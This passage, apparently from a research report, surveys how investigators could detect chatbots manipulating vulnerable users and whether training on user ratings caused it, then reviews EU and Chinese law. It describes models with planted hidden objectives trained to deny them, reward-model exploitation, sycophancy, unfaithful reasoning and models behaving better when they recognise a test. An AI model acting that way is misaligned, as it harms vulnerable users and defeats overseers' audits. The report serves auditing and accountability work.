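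When harmful conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier is right 83% of the time about both harmful and harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 83 harmful ones and 1,683 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. The classifier would still help people choose which conversations to read, because flagged conversations would be almost five times as likely to be harmful as random ones. But the number of flags would not be a reliable estimate of the number of manipulated users.

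A classifier may also fail on a user weakness absent from its training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on three of the four disclosures and tested it on the fourth, the rate at which it ranked exploitative replies above others fell from 84% to 73%, where 50% is chance. A company that trained a classifier on customers with money worries therefore couldn't rely on it to protect bereaved customers.

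Determining whether the business or the model is responsible is harder still. When the model was told to hide its goal, the trained classifiers could still recognise exploitation, but they could barely distinguish sales pressure the business had ordered from pressure the model applied on its own. Training them on examples of hidden goals made them considerably better at distinguishing the two.

Screening in stages loses some cases. The small model that Sharma and colleagues used to screen Claude conversations kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, and the rest never reached the grader.

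### Inferring a chatbot's habits from real conversations

Manipulation can also be a pattern across many replies that are each harmless on their own. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns using inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

They analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven actions, including advice, a follow-up question, emotional validation and agreement with a belief. The researchers also estimated which state tends to follow each combination of state and action. The method then looks for rewards that make the observed replies likely, assuming that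 a chatbot in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's immediate reward plus the value of what is likely to follow. For example, if a chatbot answers distress with advice three times as often as with a question, the value of advice must be higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data combined many different characters. In records of 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, its use of follow-up questions in reply to inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It also became more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere. The kinds of messages users sent didn't change measurably, so they are unlikely to explain the drift.

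A test with single messages would never have found this drift, which is the best argument for studying long records. But the drift hardly looks like manipulation to keep people talking, since a chatbot doing that would be unlikely to send them to somebody else. Chu and colleagues describe it as a gradual withdrawal from distressed users, which may be harmful in its own way.

The study also found that people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness got fewer follow-up questions from GPT-4.1 when they described outside troubles. Chu and colleagues treat comparisons between user groups as exploratory because some groups were small. No difference between user groups passed their strictest statistical check, though some differences between conversation topics did.

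The word "reward" can mislead because the method calculates one for any behaviour, including that of a chatbot that learned purely by imitation. The reward therefore summarises what the chatbot does and can't show what its developer trained it to maximise, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Overall, the method predicted replies about as well as counting how often each action followed each state, though it did better for rare states. Its categories are also too broad to identify manipulation, since advice to ring a friend and advice to end the friendship both count as advice.

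### Detecting a hidden intention in harmless-looking replies

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) looked for signs of a hidden intention in replies that contain nothing suspicious. Amram gave a small chatbot model a secret desire to harm the user, but told it that it had no opportunity to act on this and should be helpful. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Filters removed any answer that seemed harmful or unusual.

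A base model, which has had only pre-training, then scored the answers. It calculated how probable each answer $x$ was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, $h_A$, and after a neutral description, $h_B$. The evidence from $k$ answers is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\log P(x_i \mid h_A) - \log P(x_i \mid h_B)\big].$$

One answer is weak evidence, but small differences add up over many answers. With 30 answers, a set from the secretly harmful model scored higher than a set from the ordinary model 94% of the time. When Amram simply asked GPT-4.1 which instructions had produced the answers, the equivalent figure was 48%, about the same as guessing. It was 36% for the model that had written them.

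An auditor could in principle describe an assistant that wants its user to depend on it and test a companion app's replies against that description. This would be very difficult because the auditor has to guess the intention in advance, and a vague description doesn't work. When Amram described only an assistant with some hidden intention, the method also flagged a model whose instructions were just to love owls. It had mainly detected that the model had special instructions, as nearly every commercial chatbot does.

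The intention in these experiments came from an instruction, as in the studies by Jiang and DeepMind. But Amram also trained other models on the secretly harmful model's answers. The method could still identify these models by their replies, although they behaved no more harmfully than models trained on ordinary answers. A positive result would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it couldn't establish that anyone had been manipulated.

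### Do users notice for themselves?

Users notice clumsy flattery but often miss a hidden purpose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People recognised sycophancy by stock phrases of praise. Some submitted a deliberately bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object, asked another chatbot the same question, or rephrased the question to see whether the answer changed. Some pretended to be a different person, which is an informal paired-user test.

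The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they couldn't tell how many people never noticed it. Noshin and colleagues report that users facing isolation, trauma or mental illness often sought affirmation on purpose and found it helpful, so the people most at risk may also be the least inclined to check whether a chatbot's agreement is sincere.

A hidden purpose is harder to notice than flattery. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of a worse choice five to eight times higher, yet participants rated them as helpful. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), all 22 participants saw their chatbot differently once the researchers revealed its strategy. Jiang and colleagues' two human graders also struggled when they read 50 sales replies and judged whether a business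 had ordered the pressure. They were right 56% and 66% of the time when the model had instructions to hide its goal.

Software might warn people about manipulation during a conversation, but it would first have to detect it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows users which tactics a chatbot is using. It works because the researchers had access to the chatbot's plan, which users of commercial products cannot read. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their classifier did barely better than chance (kappa below 0.11).

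User complaints and ratings can reveal obvious problems, such as those in the GPT-4o update, but good ratings and a lack of complaints are weak evidence that a chatbot isn't manipulating anyone.

### False alarms and missed cases

Role-play produces many false alarms, because a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend is supposed to plead with the user to stay. Chu and colleagues removed role-play that was unconnected to the user's real identity, along with very short conversations, and kept only 145 of 553 donated transcripts. This filtering reduces false alarms but can also remove real cases, since several people in Moore and colleagues' study started with fiction and came to believe it. A better test is to have the user step out of the story, say plainly that they want to stop, and see whether the chatbot keeps pleading, because the role-play would no longer fully explain that behaviour.

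Classifiers can easily mislabel warm replies as manipulative, or manipulative replies as warm, because the two can share the same words. Suppose a user is short of money. The reply "That sounds stressful, with money so tight" expresses sympathy, while "With money so tight, the voucher is your safest choice" uses the same fact to sell something. Jiang and colleagues' classifier missed up to 30% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers but at most 16% of those to the controls. In a paired-user test, errors like these would make targeting look weaker than it is.

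Simulated users introduce their own errors. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 manipulation scenarios, acknowledges that its simulated users may lack the irrationality, changing emotions and resistance of real people. DeepMind's researchers compared the two directly and found that the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Chatbots may also depart from their scripts. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), the researchers scheduled when a chatbot should manipulate people, but human coders found the planned tactic in only 88% of those turns. They also found manipulation in 2% of the turns that were meant to be neutral. Graders should therefore judge what the chatbot wrote rather than assume it followed the script.

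A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. A message that fits loneliness, illness and a dangerous question into three neat sentences looks much more like a safety test than something a person would type. If the model is careful only with such messages, the vulnerable user in each pair will get the safer reply, and the test could make a manipulative model look protective. Testers can reduce this risk by starting from real conversations, with the users' consent, and changing a single detail. They can also mix the edited conversations with untouched ones and ask another language model to pick out the tests. If that model can reliably identify them, the model under test may be able to as well.

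## What would show that training caused the manipulation?

The strongest evidence would come from retraining the model twice, once with the suspect user data and once without it. If only the model trained with the data manipulated people, the data would be a cause. Usually only the developer can run this experiment, so everyone else has to rely on weaker evidence.

Suppose a paired-user test shows that a companion chatbot advises lonely users to drop their friends far more often than it advises other users to. Training on users' ratings could explain this, but so could several other things.

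### Other possible causes

Each of these tests changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove the operator's instructions | Lonely users still get worse advice |
| Assigned character | Replace the character with a plain assistant | Lonely users still get worse advice |
| Memory of the user | Empty the memory and put the same facts in the message | Lonely users still get worse advice |
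| Drift in a long conversation | Send the last message in a new conversation | Lonely users still get worse advice |
| Earlier training | Test the checkpoint saved just before the user-data stage | That checkpoint treats both groups alike |

If the manipulation stops when testers remove the system prompt, the prompt is necessary for it, but training may still have taught the model to respond to that prompt by manipulating people. Testers can check this by giving the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint. If only the later checkpoint manipulates lonely users, the prompt and the training caused it together.

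The choice of replacement character matters too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, asked them harmful questions, and measured how far each role moved a model's activations from those of its usual assistant character. Roles that moved the activations further tended to produce more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Replacing a jealous boyfriend with another character could therefore introduce a new problem, which is why the table suggests a plain assistant.

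Memory is the hardest of these causes to separate from training, because a model's notes may be its only evidence that a user is lonely. If testers just delete the notes, a model that had learned to target lonely users would behave well, and memory would wrongly appear to be the cause. Testers should instead move the facts from the notes into the user's message.

Memory can also make a model more agreeable without any new training. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw undue agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the synthetic user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile increased agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from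 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models' weights did not change, so a company could see a similar rise just from switching on memory.

How the product stores memories may also matter. Across three memory systems and five models, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when models used a memory system than when they read the earlier chats themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chats. *OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential wording when agents had memory, but its prompt also told the agents to use remembered details to make replies engaging, which may explain part of the change. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), however, memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, possibly because the model was bad at building them.

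Some apparent drift in long conversations may be a reaction to the latest message. Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no system prompt. The tested models' activations stayed close to the usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how far the activations were from that character, but only about 10% of the variation in how much they had moved since the previous reply. The earlier conversation can still matter, because the latest message depends on it.

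Conversation length alone is unlikely to explain the rise in inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long run of mathematics, science and coding questions before the test message, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. A conversation of the same length with a synthetic user raised it by roughly 2 points, even when a different user sent the test message.

Earlier training is the only cause in the table that nobody can check from the finished model. Yang and colleagues point out that they could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers released the checkpoints as well as the final weights.

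### The evidence in order of strength

In this invented example, testers ran 500 matched pairs on each version of the chatbot. The suspect ratings are the thumbs-ups that vulnerable users gave to harmful replies.

| Version | Harmful replies to vulnerable users | Harmful replies to control users | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user-data stage | 6% | 4% | 2 |
| After it | 36% | 5% | 31 |
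| Retrained without the suspect ratings | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| Retrained without equally many other ratings | 35% | 5% | 30 |

**Behaviour alone** is the weakest evidence of a cause. The 31-point gap shows that the finished chatbot treats vulnerable users worse, but any of the causes above could have produced it.

**Comparing checkpoints** shows when the gap appeared. It grew from 2 points to 31 during the user-data stage, so earlier training alone can't explain most of it. But a stage often includes more than one change. The company might also have introduced an automated judge, a language model that scores replies against written criteria, and that judge might favour indulgent replies regardless of the user data.

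Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this possibility. They selected 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, rewarding some for a value and others for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites. After ten steps, the difference had been only 0.3 points. The effect is modest, even with values chosen to produce it, but someone who only compared checkpoints could mistake it for the effect of user ratings.

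**Reward-model scores** show whether training gave the model an incentive to produce the behaviour. An investigator gives the reward model an honest and a manipulative reply to the same lonely user, then the same two replies to a control user. If the manipulative reply scores higher than the honest one only for the lonely user, the reward favoured the targeting that the testers found. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this shows that the incentive was present, but not that the model pursued it. Some companies train directly on thumbs-up ratings without a reward model, so in those cases the investigator would have to examine the ratings themselves.

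**Inspecting the data and ratings** can show where that incentive came from. The investigator needs to know how vulnerable users rated both honest and manipulative replies, since people who approve of everything don't reward manipulation in particular. Averages over the whole dataset can also mislead. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters preferred the more agreeable reply in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin grew to 23 points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, the less agreeable reply was preferred slightly more often for such claims. The researchers didn't train a model on these votes, so their study doesn't show how much sycophancy the votes would have caused.

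**Retraining without the suspect data** tests the cause directly. In the example, the estimated effect of the suspect ratings is

$$(36 - 5) - (7 - 4) = 28 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is nearly all of the 29-point rise. The last row of the table is a necessary control. Removing any large batch of ratings changes the training, and the gap might have shrunk simply because the model had less data to learn from. It stayed at 30 points when the company removed other ratings, so the content of the suspect ratings mattered.

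With 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5 points for the gap of 31 and 3 points for the gaps of 2 and 3. The difference between 2 and 3 could easily be chance. These margins account only for chance in which test requests were chosen. Two training runs on the same data can also turn out differently, so the company should repeat each run if it can afford to.

Even this result wouldn't show that the ratings were enough to cause the manipulation on their own. It may have taken a combination of changes, as in the earlier invented example about the GPT-4o update. The company could test this by keeping the suspect ratings and removing the other changes one at a time.

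The remaining evidence is **internal records** of what the company optimised and what its staff knew. Retraining depends on some of these records, because nobody can repeat a run without knowing its data, its settings and the weight of each reward. Others, such as test results and warnings from staff, can show that the company discovered the problem and kept the reward anyway, which an experiment can't establish. But a warning can't replace retraining as evidence that training caused the manipulation, because the person who wrote it may have been wrong about the cause.

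### A retraining test on an open model

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out most of these steps on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found that it sometimes obeyed harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do this. The model almost never did it before preference tuning, but afterwards it did so in 7.63% of replies to 120 such requests.

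The preference data consisted of 378,341 pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected. For each pair, the researchers calculated the difference between the activations for the two replies. They also calculated a direction for the harmful behaviour, in much the same way as for a persona vector. They suspected that pairs whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction contributed to the behaviour. In many of these pairs, the request was harmful, and the accepted reply obeyed it while the rejected one refused.

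They then retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint after removing or reversing 30,000 pairs (8% of the data). Reversing a pair means treating the rejected reply as the accepted one.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Most suspect pairs removed | 2.86% |
| Random pairs removed | 6.67% |
| Most suspect pairs reversed | 1.66% |
| Random pairs reversed | 4.96% |

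Removing the suspect pairs eliminated more than half of the harmful replies, while removing random pairs had little effect. This is good evidence that the suspect pairs caused much of the behaviour. The results from reversing ratings are weaker evidence, because reversing the ratings of random pairs also cut harmful replies by about a third. A company that reported only its success with reversed ratings would therefore overstate how well it had identified the cause.

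The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, respectively. A drop of almost five percentage points is therefore unlikely to be noise, though a drop of one point could be.

The 2.86% that remained may have the same cause, since the ranking may have missed some of the relevant pairs. In another test, the researchers removed all data from the four source models most overrepresented among the suspect pairs, and the best version of this brought the rate down to 1.17%.

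The study differs from the case of the lonely users in two important ways. It examined obedience to harmful requests, not manipulation, and GPT-4o graded the replies. But the same design would work with users' thumbs-up ratings. Cost is not a good reason to skip the search for suspect training examples, since ranking the whole dataset took about $30 of computing time, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair. Retraining costs extra, and Xiao and Aranguri say that the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models released with everything needed for retraining.

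Researchers can also test their methods on a trait whose cause they already know. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) altered a small part of a model's training data to teach it an undesirable trait, then tested whether methods such as filtering the data or changing the reward returned the trait to its original level. A method that fails this test shouldn't be trusted to identify an unknown cause.

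### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward

Investigators can learn a lot from records even without retraining a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. An outsider with these figures might well have blamed the system prompt, which asked for playful language.

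OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. The company also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It thinks earlier models' replies had carried the habit into later training.

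The case suggests that the system-prompt test can mislead. If a company rewarded a model for keeping people talking while it played a needy companion, the habit could spread to conversations without that character. Testers who removed the character and still found manipulation would know that the character wasn't necessary for it, but they shouldn't conclude that training with the character played no part.

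OpenAI's explanation is convincing because the checkpoints, reward scores and data all support it. However, OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only this reward removed, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. OpenAI also designed this reward itself rather than using users' ratings, and the resulting fondness for goblins was harmless. The same method of examining checkpoints, reward scores and data can still be used to investigate manipulation.

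### Alignment audits

OpenAI knew what behaviour it was looking for, but people running an alignment audit, a structured search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a trained model, often don't know that in advance.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find its objective. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often.

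AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, deferring to users who were wrong and secretly encouraging emotional attachment. All the models had also learned not to admit what they were doing. An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

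The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool writes many fragments of plain text and has the model continue them outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined or altered the model's activations sometimes helped, but none did as well.

Flattery and emotional bonding were among the easier behaviours to find, because they appeared in ordinary replies. Behaviour aimed at a particular group was much harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally, and an agent that could only use ordinary chat rarely noticed. Another tool had the models write the user's next message instead of the chatbot's. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or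 15 of 16 runs on two of these models. An auditor could use the same method on a companion chatbot to see whether it invents unusually many lonely or dependent users, though nobody has shown that this would work for behaviour learned from ratings.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations demonstrating it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Chat logs are more like the conversations, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to auditing a model trained on user data.

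Both figures may still be too optimistic. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, and allowing ten guesses makes a correct one more likely. But the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a more capable one might do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 also often left its tools unused. When it could give the model fragments of plain text to continue but had to write them itself, it didn't try this in two-thirds of the runs.

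### Why planted behaviour may be different

Unlike a planted behaviour, which starts from a written description such as "always flatters the user", manipulation learned from ratings would have no such description. It could be a collection of habits, such as agreeing more readily with lonely people and asking them fewer awkward questions, none of which looks serious by itself. An auditor could notice several of these habits and still not guess what connects them.

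Planted training is also unusually concentrated. In AuditBench, the models that learned from examples were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the target behaviour. In a real company's data, the relevant ratings might come from 2% of users and be mixed with millions of others. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that emerged more diffusely.

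But planted behaviour can be harder to find in one respect, because the models in AuditBench had learned to deny it, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may never have learned to. A more realistic benchmark would train models on ratings from simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, and give them to auditors who don't know which models had gameable users. Xiao and Aranguri's discovery in OLMo 2 is also a useful, realistic case, because the behaviour arose in ordinary training and appeared in fewer than one in ten replies even under the conditions that triggered it.

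### Confessions, written reasoning and activations

A chatbot's answer to whether it manipulates people is weak evidence in either direction. A model may deny something it does, or confess to something it doesn't do because the question suggests a confession is expected. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by adjusting their activations, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent investigating the models followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

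A model that denies exploiting its reward may still contain information that it did. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied an open replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' audit. When they asked it to review its own replies, it never admitted to exploiting the reward. They then trained a small set of additional weights that switch on after the model has replied, so that it reviews the reply honestly. This reviewer flagged 96.6% of the bad replies and correctly passed 95.3% of the good ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the replies without access to the first model's internal states flagged only 46.1% of the bad ones.

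Some of the reviews even named the invented flaw, such as a reward that favoured mentioning countries' populations, but the model's training had included documents about these flaws. A chatbot that learned from ratings would have had no such explanation of why some replies scored well, so it might be unable to explain its behaviour even if it were honest. Dietz and colleagues' result supports using such reviewers to find suspicious replies, but not to establish what caused them.

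A model's written reasoning is similarly limited as evidence because it can omit or misdescribe what influenced an answer. Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. The therapy models that Williams and colleagues trained usually described harmful advice as good for the user. Ratings or a user's loneliness may therefore have influenced a model even if its reasoning mentions neither. If the model does write that agreeing will keep a lonely user coming back, investigators have a lead to check with a paired-user test.

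Activations are better evidence of how a model produces a behaviour. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) compared a model's internal features with those of four other models to find features the others lacked. They planted odd objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, in two models. In all six runs of the main test, the planted objective ranked first among the unusual features. Suppressing the relevant features stopped the behaviour completely, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation.

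Wu and Che's test of an unmodified model, Qwen2.5, is closer to what an auditor would face. They found a group of unusual features related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how the model wrote about politics, so they affect its behaviour. But Wu and Che stress that the features are unusual only compared with the four other models, and the analysis does not show which training data produced them.

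The same would be true of a feature that became active with lonely users and made a chatbot discourage them from seeing friends. To link the feature to ratings, investigators would need to show that it grew during the user-data stage and stayed small when the company retrained the model without those ratings. Scoring the training data against the feature, as with persona vectors, could suggest which ratings to remove, but Yang and colleagues caution that such scores don't prove a cause.

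### What different investigators could establish

In this table, an auditor with model access can change the finished model's instructions and examine its activations, but doesn't have the training data.

| Question | Outsider using the product | Auditor with model access | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot treat vulnerable users worse? | Yes, with paired users | Yes, with paired users | Yes, and also in real conversations |
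| Are the instructions, character or memory necessary for it? | Only those that users can change | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal features produce it? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Did it appear during the user-data stage? | No | Only with earlier checkpoints | Yes, if it kept them |
| Did the reward favour it? | No | Only with the reward model | Yes |
| Did vulnerable users reward it? | No | Only with the ratings | Yes, if it can identify those users |
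| Does it disappear without those ratings? | No | Only with the data, a checkpoint and enough computing power | Yes, by retraining |
| What did the company know? | Only what becomes public | Only what the company hands over | Yes |

An outsider can compare two public releases of a chatbot, but this gives much weaker evidence than comparing checkpoints, because releases can differ in their instructions, memory and several training stages at once. Open models are an exception only if the developer publishes the data and checkpoints as well as the final weights. For everything else in the lower half of the table, outsiders need the company's cooperation or a legal power to obtain its records.

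The developer has the best access to the evidence, but it also has the most to lose if training is found to be the cause. It could pick suspect ratings that are unlikely to matter, retrain without them and announce that the manipulation persisted. An independent auditor can guard against this by choosing which ratings to remove, keeping the test requests secret until training is finished, and grading the replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. These tests require the old checkpoint and the ratings, so the developer has to preserve both as soon as it suspects a problem.

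## Who can demand the evidence, and what does the law forbid?

Regulators in the European Union, China and the United States can compel a company to hand over at least some of the records that would show how a chatbot learned to manipulate people, and courts can do so once somebody sues. The EU and China prohibit some manipulation by AI systems even if nobody intended it, but neither bans training on unreviewed ratings as such. The US mostly relies on general consumer protection law.

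### The two EU prohibitions

Two parts of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have applied to manipulative systems since 2 February 2025.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
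| Result | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

Both bans cover selling such a system, putting it into service and using it, so training a manipulative model is not in itself the offence, but releasing it may be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal for Article 5(1)(a) mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the wider wording. The wider wording matters for chatbots because a reply that plays on loneliness is usually visible to the user rather than subliminal.

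The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this to training. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it, either because its training data contain many examples of them or because it can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. These are the imitation and reward routes described earlier. For the first, the guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues on characterising manipulation.

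In its guidelines, the European Commission reads the word "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. It doesn't require an intention to cause harm, so manipulation that arises by accident in training may still be covered. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. One odd reply among thousands could be incidental, but it would be harder to say that of a pattern that became more common because vulnerable users approved of it. That last point is an inference from the guidelines, which the Commission describes as non-binding, and authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

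### Would the lonely man be protected?

Suppose a company trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings that nobody reviewed, and a paired-user test shows that the chatbot now discourages lonely people from seeing their friends.

Article 5(1)(b) probably wouldn't apply. The Commission excludes loneliness from that provision because anyone can be lonely, whereas extreme poverty or migration status places a person in a specific social or economic group. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If the man were 85 and the chatbot exploited his declining memory, Article 5(1)(b) would cover him because of his age. Nobody would then need to prove that the chatbot had impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

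Under Article 5(1)(a), authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. When the manipulation is personalised, the Commission allows them to consider its effect on particular people instead. Without this exception, a company could defend targeted manipulation by pointing out that the average user was unaffected.

The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Months of isolation followed by depression might qualify, though losing one friend might not. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so puts them at risk of suicide. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that is engaging but doesn't cause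 unhealthy dependence or other serious harm. Much of the sycophancy described in earlier sections would probably be lawful under Article 5 for the same reason.

Authorities must also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that never looked at its ratings would have a weak excuse, since the guidelines warn that systems can game human feedback. The excuse would be better if the company had filtered the ratings and tested the model with vulnerable users but still missed the problem. In another of the Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot urges people to exercise without rest or water. The provider did not intend this, but the chatbot is prohibited if users are likely to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider took no suitable precautions.

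An authority has to show a plausible link from the technique to the person's behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm, but it doesn't have to prove that the model learned the technique from user data. Retraining the model without the suspect ratings could show what the company should have changed, but the ban could apply without that experiment.

### Who can investigate in the EU?

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so either the man or his friend could do it. If the case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

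The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets authorities demand the documents, data and technical information they need to check compliance. On a natural reading, this includes system prompts, ratings and reward models. Users have much weaker rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a user can request their own conversations and ratings but not anyone else's, so they couldn't find out whether a chatbot treated lonely users differently.

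It is uncertain whether any authority has opened an Article 5 case on facts like these. The Commission approved its draft guidelines two days after the bans took effect, so it had no decisions to draw on and borrowed from consumer law instead. In a related case under data-protection law, Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The authority also opened a separate privacy inquiry into the data used to train the underlying model, in which it is requesting some of the records that an investigation of manipulation would need.

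### China's rules on emotional chatbots

China's rules address the lonely man's situation more directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and are translated in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction, so JD.com's shopping assistant would probably be outside the rules.

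Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also prohibits using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Neither clause requires significant harm or mentions intent. A chatbot that flattered the man into relying on it and dropping his friend would fit the first clause closely.

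Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A reward signal could be the best evidence of such a goal. If a company trained its chatbot to maximise session length, investigators could ask why it chose that measure and whether it knew what behaviour this would encourage. But rewarding long sessions doesn't necessarily mean the company sought dependence, and Article 10 doesn't specifically address reward signals.

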